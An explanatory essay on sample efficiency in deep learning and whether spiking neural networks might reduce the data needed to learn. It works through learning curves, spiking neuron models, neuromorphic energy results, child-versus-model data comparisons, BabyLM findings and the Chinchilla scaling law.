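# Sample Efficiency in Deep Learning, and Whether Spiking Neural Networks Could Improve It

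## What are sample efficiency and spiking neural networks?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large artificial neural networks on data, such as photographs, text or an agent's own attempts at a task. These networks usually need far more examples than a person does to reach a given level of skill. Nerve cells in the brain signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which the networks behind today's chatbots lack. This difference led to the proposal that spiking neural networks (SNNs), whose units exchange spikes, may learn from less data, as brains do.

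In *Spark*, which describes their software for simulating SNNs, Franco and Gershenson (2026) call present-day networks inefficient in data as well as energy. They report a "collective hunch" that effective plasticity, meaning rules by which connections change with experience, could bring SNNs closer to the brain's efficiency at learning. They also admit that SNNs remain hard to train for virtually every task. "Hunch" seems the right word, because the brain's ability to learn from little data could come from spiking, from the wiring that evolution has shaped before birth, from learning continuously instead of in a separate training phase, or from some mixture of these.

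### Counting examples

Sample efficiency is how few examples or interactions a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. An example might be a labeled photograph. For an agent that learns by acting, an interaction might be one move in a game. Sample efficiency can't be measured without specifying the level of performance to reach.

The simplest formal version appears in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022), under the name sample complexity. For a tolerated error ε,

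n(ε) = the smallest n for which the expected error after training on n examples is at most ε.

Low sample complexity means high sample efficiency. The definition includes the word "expected" because performance depends partly on which twenty photographs the learner happens to receive. Experimenters therefore repeat the training with different draws and average the results.

Learning theorists often use a definition of sample complexity that requires more certainty. *Automata Cascades* (2022) starts with the set F of all functions the learner could end up with, and defines sample complexity as the smallest number of examples sufficient to pick, with probability at least 1 − η, a function whose error is within ε of the best one in F. If F is finite, this number grows no faster than (log|F| − log η)/ε². Halving ε quadruples that bound, while squaring the number of candidate functions only doubles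 the log|F| term. Because this definition measures error relative to the best function in F, a learner with only one function needs no examples, yet it may still be useless. Error on an absolute scale is therefore the safer measure for comparing an SNN with a conventional network.

A plot of expected error against the number of training examples is a learning curve. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, review decades of attempts to fit such curves with a formula, and one that often fits well is a power law with a floor: error = a·n^(−b) + c, where c is the error that remains however much data arrives. Take two invented learners of this kind, with errors in percent:

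- Learner A: error = 10 + 30/√n
- Learner B: error = 2 + 90/√n

| Target error | Examples A needs | Examples B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 25 |
| 12% | 225 | 81 |
| 5% | never reaches it | 900 |

A looks almost three times as sample-efficient as B at a target error rate of 20%, but the reverse is true at 12%. The curves cross at about 56 examples, where both learners err 14% of the time. Reporting only the result at nine examples, or only the result at 900, would mislead the reader about which learner does better at the other end of the curve.

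Real learning curves often cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression, which draws a straight boundary between classes, with decision trees, which can draw more complicated ones. The curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with logistic regression ahead on small samples and the trees ahead on large ones. In another comparison, the curves for logistic regression and a method called naive Bayes crossed on 7 of 15 datasets. The curves of deep networks can cross too. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), the image network DenseNet121 scores significantly higher than another, MobileNetV2, after 24 training examples from PCam, a collection of tissue images, but significantly lower after 240.

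Individual curves can also depart from the expected shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) built a large database of learning curves on tabular data and found that in about 14% of them, more data sometimes makes the error worse or the gains do not diminish smoothly. For the multilayer perceptron, a basic conventional network, the share was 27.9%. Such a curve may fall below a target error and then rise above it again. The number of examples needed is then somewhat ambiguous, and the whole curve is better evidence than one point on it.

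Most learners have settings that the experimenter chooses, and these also affect how well they learn from limited data. Viering and Loog point out that the best settings can depend strongly on the amount of data, so a learner tuned on a large dataset may do worse on a small one than it would with better settings. The cleanest test of whether spiking reduces the data needed would therefore give a spiking and a non-spiking network the same examples, labels, prior training, network size and tuning effort.

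### Conventional networks and how they learn

A conventional network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in real numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A popular function outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit's output, also a real number, goes to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in the brightness of each pixel and the last layer outputs scores for "cat", "dog" and so on. The network's abilities depend on its weights, and a large language model has billions of them.

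Training means finding good weights. Nearly all of deep learning does this by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a unit has a single weight w, currently 1, and outputs w × x. The training example pairs the input x = 2 with the correct output 3. The unit outputs 2, so its squared error is 1. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 3) × 2 = −4, so raising w lowers the error. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a small fraction of the slope, here 0.05, which gives 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2. The output is now 2.4 and the squared error is 0.36. The output is still wrong, and the next example will change the weight again.

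In a deep network, a weight in an early layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to find the slope of the error with respect to every weight in a single pass. Gradient descent then uses those slopes to change the weights.

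Developers usually train large models in stages. Pretraining is broad early training on a large body of data, before developers adapt the model to particular tasks. A language model trains on text, which it reads in tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It learns to predict the next token, and the resulting weights are the starting point for later work such as answering questions or writing code.

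This makes examples harder to count. Suppose a network trains on ten million assorted photographs and then learns to recognise a rare bird from 50 labelled pictures. Its sample count could be 50 or 10,000,050, depending on the question. A conservationist with 50 pictures and a free pretrained model cares about the 50. Someone asking whether the learning method is sample-efficient should use the larger count, or at least compare the network with one that trained on the same ten million photographs.

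A learner's prior is whatever it assumes or knows before it sees the examples being counted. Pretraining supplies a prior, and so does the network's design, because a network that can express only certain functions rules out the rest in advance. Restricting the functions this way shrinks F in the formula from *Automata Cascades*. For example, cutting the candidates from a million to a thousand halves log|F|. But the restriction may also rule out the right function, which is one way to end up like Learner A, learning quickly at first but getting stuck at 10% error.

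People also have priors. Franco and Gershenson remark that agents built on conventional networks struggle with simple tasks in the video game Minecraft after the equivalent of hundreds of hours of training, while a child of four or five does well within a few hours. But the child has already spent years looking at objects, moving through rooms and watching other people, and has also inherited priors from evolution. *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, an essay in The Transmitter, argues that the brain needs less data because the genome carries compressed instructions for wiring up circuits, which can then perform complex tasks without vast experience. If so, a network that copied the spikes but not the inherited wiring would lack the source of the brain's sample efficiency. The essay is an expert's argument and reports no experiment that separates the effects of spikes from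 those of inherited wiring, so it cannot settle the question. It does show that claiming spikes reduce the data needed for learning requires more evidence than the fact that brains use them.

### A spiking neuron, step by step

*An Introduction to Spiking Neural Networks* (Jang, Simeone and colleagues, 2018) describes two differences between spiking and conventional units. A spiking unit has an internal state that changes over time, whereas a conventional unit is static and gives the same output for the same inputs, whatever came before. A spiking unit also sends either a pulse (1) or nothing (0) at each moment, rather than a real number.

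The standard simple model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its origins go back to 1907, when the French physiologist Louis Lapicque stimulated the nerve of a frog's leg with currents of various strengths and durations and timed the twitch. He concluded that the nerve behaves roughly like an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons from Deep Learning*, derive from that circuit an update rule that a computer can run one time step after another:

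U(t) = β·U(t − 1) + I(t) − θ·S(t − 1)

Here U is the neuron's voltage, β is the leak factor (the share of the voltage that carries over from one step to the next), I is the weighted input at each step, and θ is the threshold. The output S is 1 if the voltage exceeds θ and 0 otherwise. The last term resets the voltage after a spike.

Let the leak factor be 0.9, the threshold 1, and the input a steady 0.3 per step, with the voltage starting at zero.

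| Step | Left over from the step before | Input | Voltage | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | no |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.3 | 0.57 | no |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.3 | 0.813 | no |
| 4 | 0.732 | 0.3 | 1.03 | yes |

At the fourth step the voltage passes the threshold, so the neuron fires and its voltage resets. Some programmers reset the voltage to zero, after which it climbs through the same values again and the neuron fires every fourth step. The equation above subtracts the threshold instead, which leaves a voltage of about 0.23 at step five, and the second spike comes at step nine. Eshraghian and colleagues found that a variant of the subtraction can make networks perform better, but they leave open why.

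Because of the leak, a steady input of 0.09 per step never makes the neuron fire, since the voltage rises towards 0.9 and stays there. The leak also makes the neuron sensitive to when its inputs arrive, as well as to how large they are. Two pulses of 0.6 in successive steps bring the voltage to 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14 and cause a spike. If the second pulse comes five steps after the first, only 0.35 of the first remains, so the total is 0.95 and the neuron does not fire. This sensitivity to timing is built into SNNs, but conventional networks can also acquire a memory of past inputs through feedback connections.

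Ordinary data must become spikes at some point for an SNN to use it. In rate coding, a brighter pixel produces more spikes, while in latency coding it produces an earlier spike. Eshraghian and colleagues warn that converting a non-spiking dataset in such ways almost always reduces accuracy somewhat, because information is lost.

Rate coding also lets engineers train a conventional network and then convert it to an SNN. Jang and colleagues explain that, given enough time steps, a network of integrate-and-fire neurons can approximate a conventional network with the same layout and weights, using firing rates to represent the conventional neurons' real-valued outputs. The converted SNN may save energy, but it takes exactly as many training examples as the original network because it reuses that network's weights.

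Training an SNN directly with gradient descent is difficult because the neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its slope is zero on either side and undefined at the jump. Researchers either use surrogate gradients, which replace the undefined slope with a smooth approximation, or drop backpropagation and use a local learning rule such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP). STDP adjusts a connection according to which of its two neurons fired first. If SNNs do learn from fewer examples, the learning rule is at least as likely a cause as the spikes. This fits the hunch Franco and Gershenson describe, which is about plasticity.

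### Data, computation, energy and response time

In this field, "efficient" and "fast" can refer to four different quantities: the number of examples a learner needs, the computation its training takes, the energy it uses, and its response time (the delay between an input and the trained network's answer).

Sample efficiency can change independently of computation, energy use and training time. If a network trains on 1,000 images and goes through the whole set 50 times, it has used 1,000 examples and processed 50,000 presentations. Doubling the passes to 100 doubles the computation but not the number of examples. Running the same training on a chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation cuts energy use by a factor of ten, but the network still needs its 1,000 images. An agent that masters a game overnight by having a thousand copies play for ten hours each has learned quickly in elapsed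 time, but it has used 10,000 hours of play.

"Learning curve" can refer to two different plots. Viering and Loog use the term only for error against the number of examples, and call error against passes through the data a "training curve". But they note that many neural-network researchers call the latter a learning curve too. A steeper curve in an SNN paper may therefore mean that the network needed fewer passes over the same data, rather than fewer examples.

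Most published advantages of SNNs concern energy and response time, and they usually depend on special hardware such as neuromorphic chips, which are processors with a layout loosely modelled on the brain. These chips keep memory and computation together, whereas an ordinary computer moves data between separate parts. Their circuits do work mainly when a spike arrives, so they do little work when there are few spikes. Intel, whose Loihi 2 is among the best-known research chips of this type, says the aim is to minimise activity and data movement. According to The Transmitter, the brain uses little power for a similar reason: nerve cells in the cortex fire only about once every ten seconds on average, and most of their energy goes into firing.

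The energy savings can be large. Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* reports that a spiking network playing the video game Pong on BrainScaleS-2, a European neuromorphic chip, used a thousandth of the energy that a simulation of the same network used on an ordinary processor. Both machines ran the same network, so the saving came from the hardware. The article also reports that a Loihi 2 chip running a modified version of a conventional deep-learning algorithm used 1/150th of the energy of a graphics processor on one video task. *Loihi* (2018), which introduced Intel's earlier chip, reports a more than thousandfold improvement in energy multiplied by time on a class of optimisation problems. Intel also reports that most of its Loihi demonstrations drew far less than 1 watt, against tens to hundreds of watts for standard processors, and that the best responded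 very quickly. These last figures are Intel's account of its own product, though it concedes in the same document that Loihi has exposed weaknesses in current neuromorphic computing. None of these results is a reduction in the number of training examples.

Readers could easily get a different impression from the Bernstein Network's *New Training Technique for Highly Efficient AI Methods*, a news item about research at the University of Bonn. It opens with the vast quantities of data and massive amounts of energy that systems like ChatGPT consume, then presents spiking neurons as a possible solution because they use less energy. It doesn't explain how they would reduce the need for data.

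Neuromorphic researchers also tend not to measure sample efficiency directly. *NeuroBench* (2023) is a shared benchmark for neuromorphic algorithms and hardware. *Continual Learning with Neuromorphic Computing* (2024) lists NeuroBench's metrics as correctness, memory footprint, number of operations and sparsity for algorithms, and correctness, timing and efficiency for whole systems. The list does not include the number of training examples. However, one of the benchmark's four algorithm tasks, few-shot continual learning, is relevant because a system has to learn new categories from a handful of examples each.

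*Efficient Training of Spiking Neural Networks by Spike-aware Data Pruning* (2025) reports that evaluation of SNNs has shifted to large datasets such as ImageNet, which has over a million training images. It also reports that datasets from event-based cameras, which register changes in brightness, have grown from about a thousand examples in an early one to more than a hundred thousand in a recent one. The paper's method shortens training by discarding uninformative examples, but it needs the full dataset to choose which ones to discard.

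## How much more data do machines use than people?

By simple word counts, language models use many thousands of times more data than people. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, says that children can acquire language from less than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. The biggest models now exceed that range. An essay on the web forum LessWrong lists the training text of several open models: 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, these models read between 110,000 and 300,000 times as many words as a child hears by about age 12.

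The child's 100 million words is a round number. The essay traces it to a 2017 study of children up to the age of four, who heard a few million adult words a year. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions of words by age 12, which the BabyLM organisers round up. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) uses a higher rate, about 50 million words by age five. A factor of two or three hardly matters when the gap is 100,000, but it would matter if corrections brought the gap down to ten.

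The LessWrong author also gives figures for two other common comparisons, driving and the video game StarCraft II. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software. A person can become competitive at StarCraft II in well under a year. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the game's top league in 2019, first imitated 971,000 recorded human games, or about 18.5 years of play at ten minutes a game. It then improved by playing against versions of itself for the equivalent of about 13,300 years, which the LessWrong author estimates from the published speed of the 12 training set-ups and their 44-day run.

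| Skill | Person | Machine | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 million words | 15 to 40 trillion tokens | 110,000 to 300,000 |
| Driving | 30 hours, or 900 miles at 30 mph | 200 million miles (Waymo) | 220,000 |
| StarCraft II | under a year | 18.5 years of human games, 13,300 of self-play | over 13,000 |

### Are these comparisons fair?

The language row compares the word counts of a model and a child at different levels of performance. A model trained on trillions of tokens can pass the bar exam and write complex computer programs, as The Transmitter notes, and no 12-year-old can. Some of the extra text taught the model things the child doesn't know.

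The driving figures have a different weakness. Many of the fleet's miles may never have become training examples, but the 200 million figure also leaves out the billions of simulated miles Waymo uses to train its software. The teenager's thirty hours leave out even more, because they exclude everything learned in childhood. The LessWrong post describes driving lessons as fine-tuning after roughly two decades of pretraining.

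Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose views the author disputes, accepts this point in a reply but thinks a gap remains. He argues that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, add thirty hours in a real car, and get a human-level driver. If this were possible, he says, someone would already have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla are doing. The author disagrees that it would be easier, partly because a network comparable to a brain would not fit on a car's computer. The author gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system would learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of real driving. Even at an hour a day, two years is more than twenty times the teenager's thirty hours, so the author's estimate still leaves a gap, though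 it is a guess about a system nobody has built.

With AlphaStar, as with pretraining, the right count depends on the question. The 18.5 years matter to a developer short of recorded human games, but the 13,300 years of self-play seem the better figure for comparing a machine with a person. Byrnes makes this argument about AlphaZero, a related program for chess and other board games that trained on 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", the 40 million would still be an important fact about how it learns. A person playing chess in his head is mostly not attending to anything else, so his mental practice has to fit into the same waking hours as his other experience, and a lifetime of those is far shorter than 13,300 years.

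What a human player does have is a lifetime of experience with things that resemble those in the game. How much is that worth?

### Removing what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to measure it by making human priors useless. They took a simple platform game, the kind in which a small figure climbs ladders and avoids monsters, and altered its appearance. A new player normally assumes that the human-looking figure is the one to control, that falling is bad, that spikes hurt and that keys open doors. As the LessWrong author describes the experiment, different versions of the game attacked different assumptions:

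- uniform blocks replaced recognisable objects, which hid their meaning;
- extra blocks scattered about the screen made it hard to tell which things were objects worth attention;
- textures in the background hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use;
- things with the same function no longer looked alike;
- the whole game turned by 90 degrees, so that gravity pulled sideways.

Single changes slowed people down substantially. When the researchers masked the main object-related cues together, the time to finish rose from about 2 minutes to more than 20. Players explored almost at random, and many reported resorting to memorising moves.

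The researchers also tested a curiosity-driven learning agent on a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or their uses barely affected the agent, because it had never relied on such knowledge. It slowed down only when the researchers removed visual similarity.

Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at learning this game. The true factor is probably larger, because even in the hardest version players could still find their way around a space, and they still expected objects to persist and actions to have consequences. But this is one short game, and the measure is completion time rather than the number of moves, so we can't assume the same tenfold effect in StarCraft or driving.

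A commenter on the LessWrong essay cites an experiment that took the opposite approach. Researchers hand-coded general human assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program, which then learned Atari-style games from nearly as little experience as people need. The program was not a deep network, so the result doesn't show that deep learning would gain as much from the same assumptions. But it is consistent with Dubey and colleagues' finding that a large part of the human advantage comes from what players already know.

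### How much data does a child take in through the eyes?

Some of that prior knowledge comes from the child's own senses, which the 100 million words leave out. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun estimated how much a child has seen by the age of four:

2 million optic-nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 waking hours ≈ 1.15 petabytes

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. LeCun's comparison uses a text corpus of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 0.02 petabytes. By these numbers, a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus, and a 12-year-old about 170 times as much.

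The LessWrong author, who reproduces the sum, thinks that it overstates what each fibre carries. Koch and colleagues (2006) recorded from the retinas of guinea pigs and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through roughly a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre per second, an eighth of LeCun's 10 bytes. The two eyes also see much the same scene, so the author lets the second eye add 20% instead of doubling the total. With about 200 million waking seconds by age 12, the corrected sum is:

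1 million fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 200 million seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

This is about 300 terabytes. The author also updates the text corpus to 40 trillion tokens and measures its information content instead of its size on disk. At one bit per character, a token of about four characters carries about 4 bits, so the corpus holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. The child's visual stream is 15 times larger.

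That ratio depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Counting the text at its full 16 bits per token lowers it to 4, while assuming a corpus of 15 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion raises it to 40.

A bigger problem is that the two sides of the ratio are measured differently. The figure of one bit per character counts only the information in English that a good reader could not have predicted. The retinal figure includes some compression by the eye, but it still counts a great deal that the child could have predicted from a moment or a day earlier, as the author acknowledges. For example, a child learns little from looking at the same bedroom wall every evening. If about 93% of the retinal signal were predictable in this way, the child's data advantage over the text corpus would disappear.

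*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, goes further and calls the raw sensory bitrate meaningless. Gwern observes that the content of an image is usually equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. Suppose a child took in one new image every second, worth 1,000 tokens. Twelve years would then amount to 200 billion tokens, or 1/200 of a 40-trillion-token corpus. The rate of one image per second is invented, and an image token is not quite the same as a text token. But two defensible ways of counting give answers that differ by a factor of about 3,000, enough to change whether the child or the language model has had more data.

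Comparing blind and sighted people is one way to test how much visual data matters to intelligence. Byrnes estimates from memory that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. Yet he thinks people who are blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are just as intelligent and competent as others, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Gwern says something similar about reasoning but adds that deaf or blind people do much worse on language tasks. Neither gives test results.

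The strength of this argument depends on how much data the other senses deliver. If vision makes up 99% of the total, a child blind from birth receives about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, around a seventh of the text corpus, and still learns to reason normally. The LessWrong author, however, thinks that sound, touch and the sense of the body's position might roughly double the visual figure, in which case a blind child would still receive far more data than the language model. The normal reasoning of blind children is therefore good evidence that people don't need visual data, but weaker evidence that they don't need much sensory data.

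The quality of a child's input may matter more than its quantity. According to the LessWrong post, a child who hears "zebra" while looking at a striped, horse-like animal already has a category ready for the word, whereas a model trained only on text has to work out the meaning from the surrounding words. This is plausible, and researchers can test it by giving networks pictures along with words. The results so far have been discouraging, as the BabyLM Challenge illustrates below.

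### What can evolution pass on?

The other source of human priors is inherited wiring, which The Transmitter's essay credits to 500 million years of evolution. This wiring reaches a newborn through what the essay calls the "genomic bottleneck", an idea associated with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. The genome is a bottleneck because it is small compared with the brain it has to build.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and only some of them affect the brain. Each pair can take four forms, or 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain has perhaps 150 trillion connections. Even if the entire genome described only those connections, it would have one bit for every 25,000 of them.

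The genome therefore cannot store a finished weight for each connection, as a file stores a pretrained network. Its instructions have to cover many connections at once, for example by setting which types of cell connect to each other and how connections change with experience. The genome can also specify drives. Adam Marblestone has suggested that inborn rewards such as hunger, pain, curiosity and social approval explain much of human sample efficiency, because they steer a child towards useful experience. The LessWrong author discusses this view and accepts that curiosity is part of the answer, but doubts that drives explain most of the gap.

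Neither the number of ancestral lives nor the size of the genome shows how much training data this inheritance replaces. Each ancestor's life could count as data, since it was a trial whose outcome affected which genes survived, and the total would far exceed any text corpus. But almost all of that experience is lost, and a person inherits no more than 750 megabytes. Even so, a short inherited instruction can save a lot of learning. In terms of the sample-complexity bound from *Automata Cascades*, every bit of correct prior knowledge can halve the number of functions the learner still has to consider.

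Gwern has a separate reason to doubt that evolution gave humans a much better learning method. Human brains look increasingly like scaled-up primate brains, and the search for major mutations that set humans apart has failed. If that is right, other animals share most of what evolution built into human brains, and it would help more with seeing and moving than with grammar.

The dispute over inborn knowledge has been fiercest over grammar. Noam Chomsky argued in 1965 that what a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, so the child must be born with constraints that pick out the right ones. Language models have no such constraints built in. If one learned grammar as well as people do from only as many words as a child hears, it would undermine Chomsky's argument and eliminate most of the gap between how much language data machines and people need.

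### Training networks on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which has run since 2023, comes close to that experiment. Participants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The best-known test is BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and the other differing from it by a small error. A model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50%.

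In a review of the challenge and related studies, Bazin and colleagues report that the best score is 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. GPT-BERT, a model that learns to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones, achieved both. Individual people score about 90%, and the pooled judgement of 20 people scores 96%. The review compares models with adults because studies suggest that children process syntax much like adults by the age of five.

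A network trained on about as many words as a child encounters scores within about four points of an individual person on basic grammar. Training on ten times as much text raised its score by only five points, which suggests that most of this learning happens early.

Models do much worse on the rarer constructions that Chomsky's argument rests on. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2, an older and simpler model, scored 65% on a test of these constructions. It barely beat chance at forming questions, and increasing the training data to 50 million words made no difference. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the models have not refuted the case for inborn grammar. They have not proved it either, because the failure of current networks is weak evidence about networks in general.

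The comparison also favours the networks more than the word limits suggest. Most models in the review were trained on their corpus 3 to 10 times over, so a network limited to 100 million words may have processed a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers set no limit on repetition in the first two rounds, arguing that people revisit experiences in memory, but since 2025 they have capped it, in effect at about ten passes. The text isn't very childlike either. Only about 10% of the training data for the GPT-BERT that won in 2024 was speech directed at children, and the rest included web pages and synthetic text.

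Training language models on conversations with children seems to make little difference. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of these conversations got the same BLiMP score as models trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. They think this suggests that networks and children learn differently, since children seem to benefit from being spoken to, at least in English. The result is also evidence against the idea that choosing better training text would be enough to close the data gap between machines and people.

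*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest complete round. In the 100-million-word track, the best new model averaged 39.0 over all tests, below the 43.5 of the organisers' baseline, a retrained GPT-BERT. In the 10-million-word track, two new models averaged 42.3, above the best baseline's 37.4. Some models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which had trained on vastly more text. All of them scored below people on GLUE, which tests language understanding.

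Other abilities barely appeared. The organisers had hoped to test models by putting instructions and examples in the input, but found that robust in-context learning does not emerge from so little data. In-context learning means picking up a task from the input without any change to the weights. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for it developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. One paper they honoured tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by being irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children.

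The 2026 round ends with a workshop in late October, so only its public leaderboard is available. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best grammar scores as of 6 May: 80.75% for English after about 100 million words, and 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese after 50 million words each. The tests differ between languages, but the similar scores suggest that the results are not specific to English.

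*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 10-million-word leaderboard as it stood on 8 September, when the paper's own model led with an overall score of 42.25. The ten models it lists scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a test of grammar. GPT-BERT had earlier scored 81%, possibly because it was trained before the cap on repetition, and possibly because the 2026 models are ranked on nine measures rather than on grammar alone. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, the same ten models scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. A network evidently learns a fair amount of grammar from ten million words of text, but almost nothing about how objects behave.

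If the argument about the child's senses is right, pictures should help with that. BabyLM had a track for models trained on images and text together, but the organisers have folded it into the main tracks (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). It attracted few entries, and none beat the organisers' baselines. This is a weak test of what sight does for a child. The track had only one entry in 2025, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image features they supplied may have held models back. Captions and still photographs also lack most of what a child gets from moving about and handling things.

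Vision researchers have come closer to giving machines and young animals the same experience. Vong and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, used video from a camera worn on a child's head. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey et al., 2023) compared the vision of chicks raised in virtual reality with that of a vision transformer, a widely used type of conventional image network. Gwern counts both studies among the narrow comparisons in which networks look roughly as good as brains at learning from small data. He cites them in passing and gives no scores, so his verdict is weaker evidence than BabyLM's numbers. Controlling what the chicks saw from hatching does rule out the years of earlier visual experience that spoil most comparisons with people, though it can't rule out what the genome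 provides.

### How large is the remaining gap?

For basic grammar, the difference in data is small. The best networks come within a few points of an individual person after training on a similar number of words, though they read them repeatedly. GPT-BERT gained five points from a tenfold increase in text, but another tenfold increase, to a billion words, probably would not close the remaining distance. A 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on trillions of tokens does about as well on BLiMP as the best small models, so the extra text must be improving something other than basic grammar. Most of the 100,000-fold ratio for language therefore reflects how much more the large models learn, and it is a poor measure of how inefficiently they learn what a child knows.

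There is no reliable ratio for the harder parts of language. In Bazin and colleagues' review, networks fail to form questions properly with every child-sized amount of data, so these experiments give only a lower limit on the data they need. Work on in-context learning gives a rough estimate of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, some 20 to 40 times a child's 100 million words. This estimate comes from one line of work on one mechanism, and a different kind of network might need less.

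The gaps for games and driving are even less certain. Nobody has measured how much prior knowledge helps in StarCraft. If it helped by a factor of ten, as in Dubey and colleagues' game, AlphaStar's ratio would fall from over 13,000 to over 1,300. In driving, the optimistic guess in the LessWrong post leaves a gap of at least twentyfold, and Byrnes would expect a larger one.

The sensory correction is the hardest to apply because it could erase the gap or barely change it. The LessWrong post estimates that a 12-year-old has received 15 times as much information as a large text corpus contains, which would mean that people are not more sample-efficient than machines. If we exclude whatever the child could have predicted, the language model may have received hundreds of times more information than the child. Choosing between these counts would require measuring how much new information a child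 receives in a day, and the published estimates measure information only as far as the retina.

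## Why do neural networks need so much data?

A language model improves only slowly as its training text grows. Developers have measured the rate of improvement because they need to know it before they pay for a large training run. They train many small models, record each one's error, and fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. A scaling law describes this slow improvement without explaining it, but it is precise enough to test one popular explanation, that people need less data because their brains are larger than the networks.

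### The Chinchilla scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (nearly all of which are weights) on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used the results to design a larger model, Chinchilla, after which the law is named. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

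Their fitted numbers were somewhat off, because the fitting program stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from a chart, set aside five that the formula fits badly, and obtained:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss, the measure of error that language models are trained to reduce. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among e² ≈ 7.4 equally likely tokens.

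- The first term, 1.8172, is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and unlimited text. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the unpredictability of language itself. It corresponds to about six equally likely tokens.
- The size term, 482.01/N^0.3478, is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters.
- The data term, 2085.43/D^0.3658, is the penalty for finite training.

The data term may reflect both too little information and too few training steps, because in these experiments training on more tokens also meant taking more steps. Repeated passes over the same text can reduce the term somewhat.

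Halving the data term requires doubling D^0.3658, so D must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.3658) ≈ 6.65. The exponent's standard error of 0.02 gives a range of roughly 6.0 to 7.4. With Hoffmann and colleagues' uncorrected exponent of 0.2849, the factor would be above 11.

Training a model of Chinchilla's size on 6.65 times as much text would lower its total loss by only 2%. But small differences in loss matter. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that took a similar amount of computation to train, although the formula predicts a difference of only 1.3% in their losses.

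| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Imaginary | infinite | 188 billion | 0 | 0.1567 | 1.9739 |

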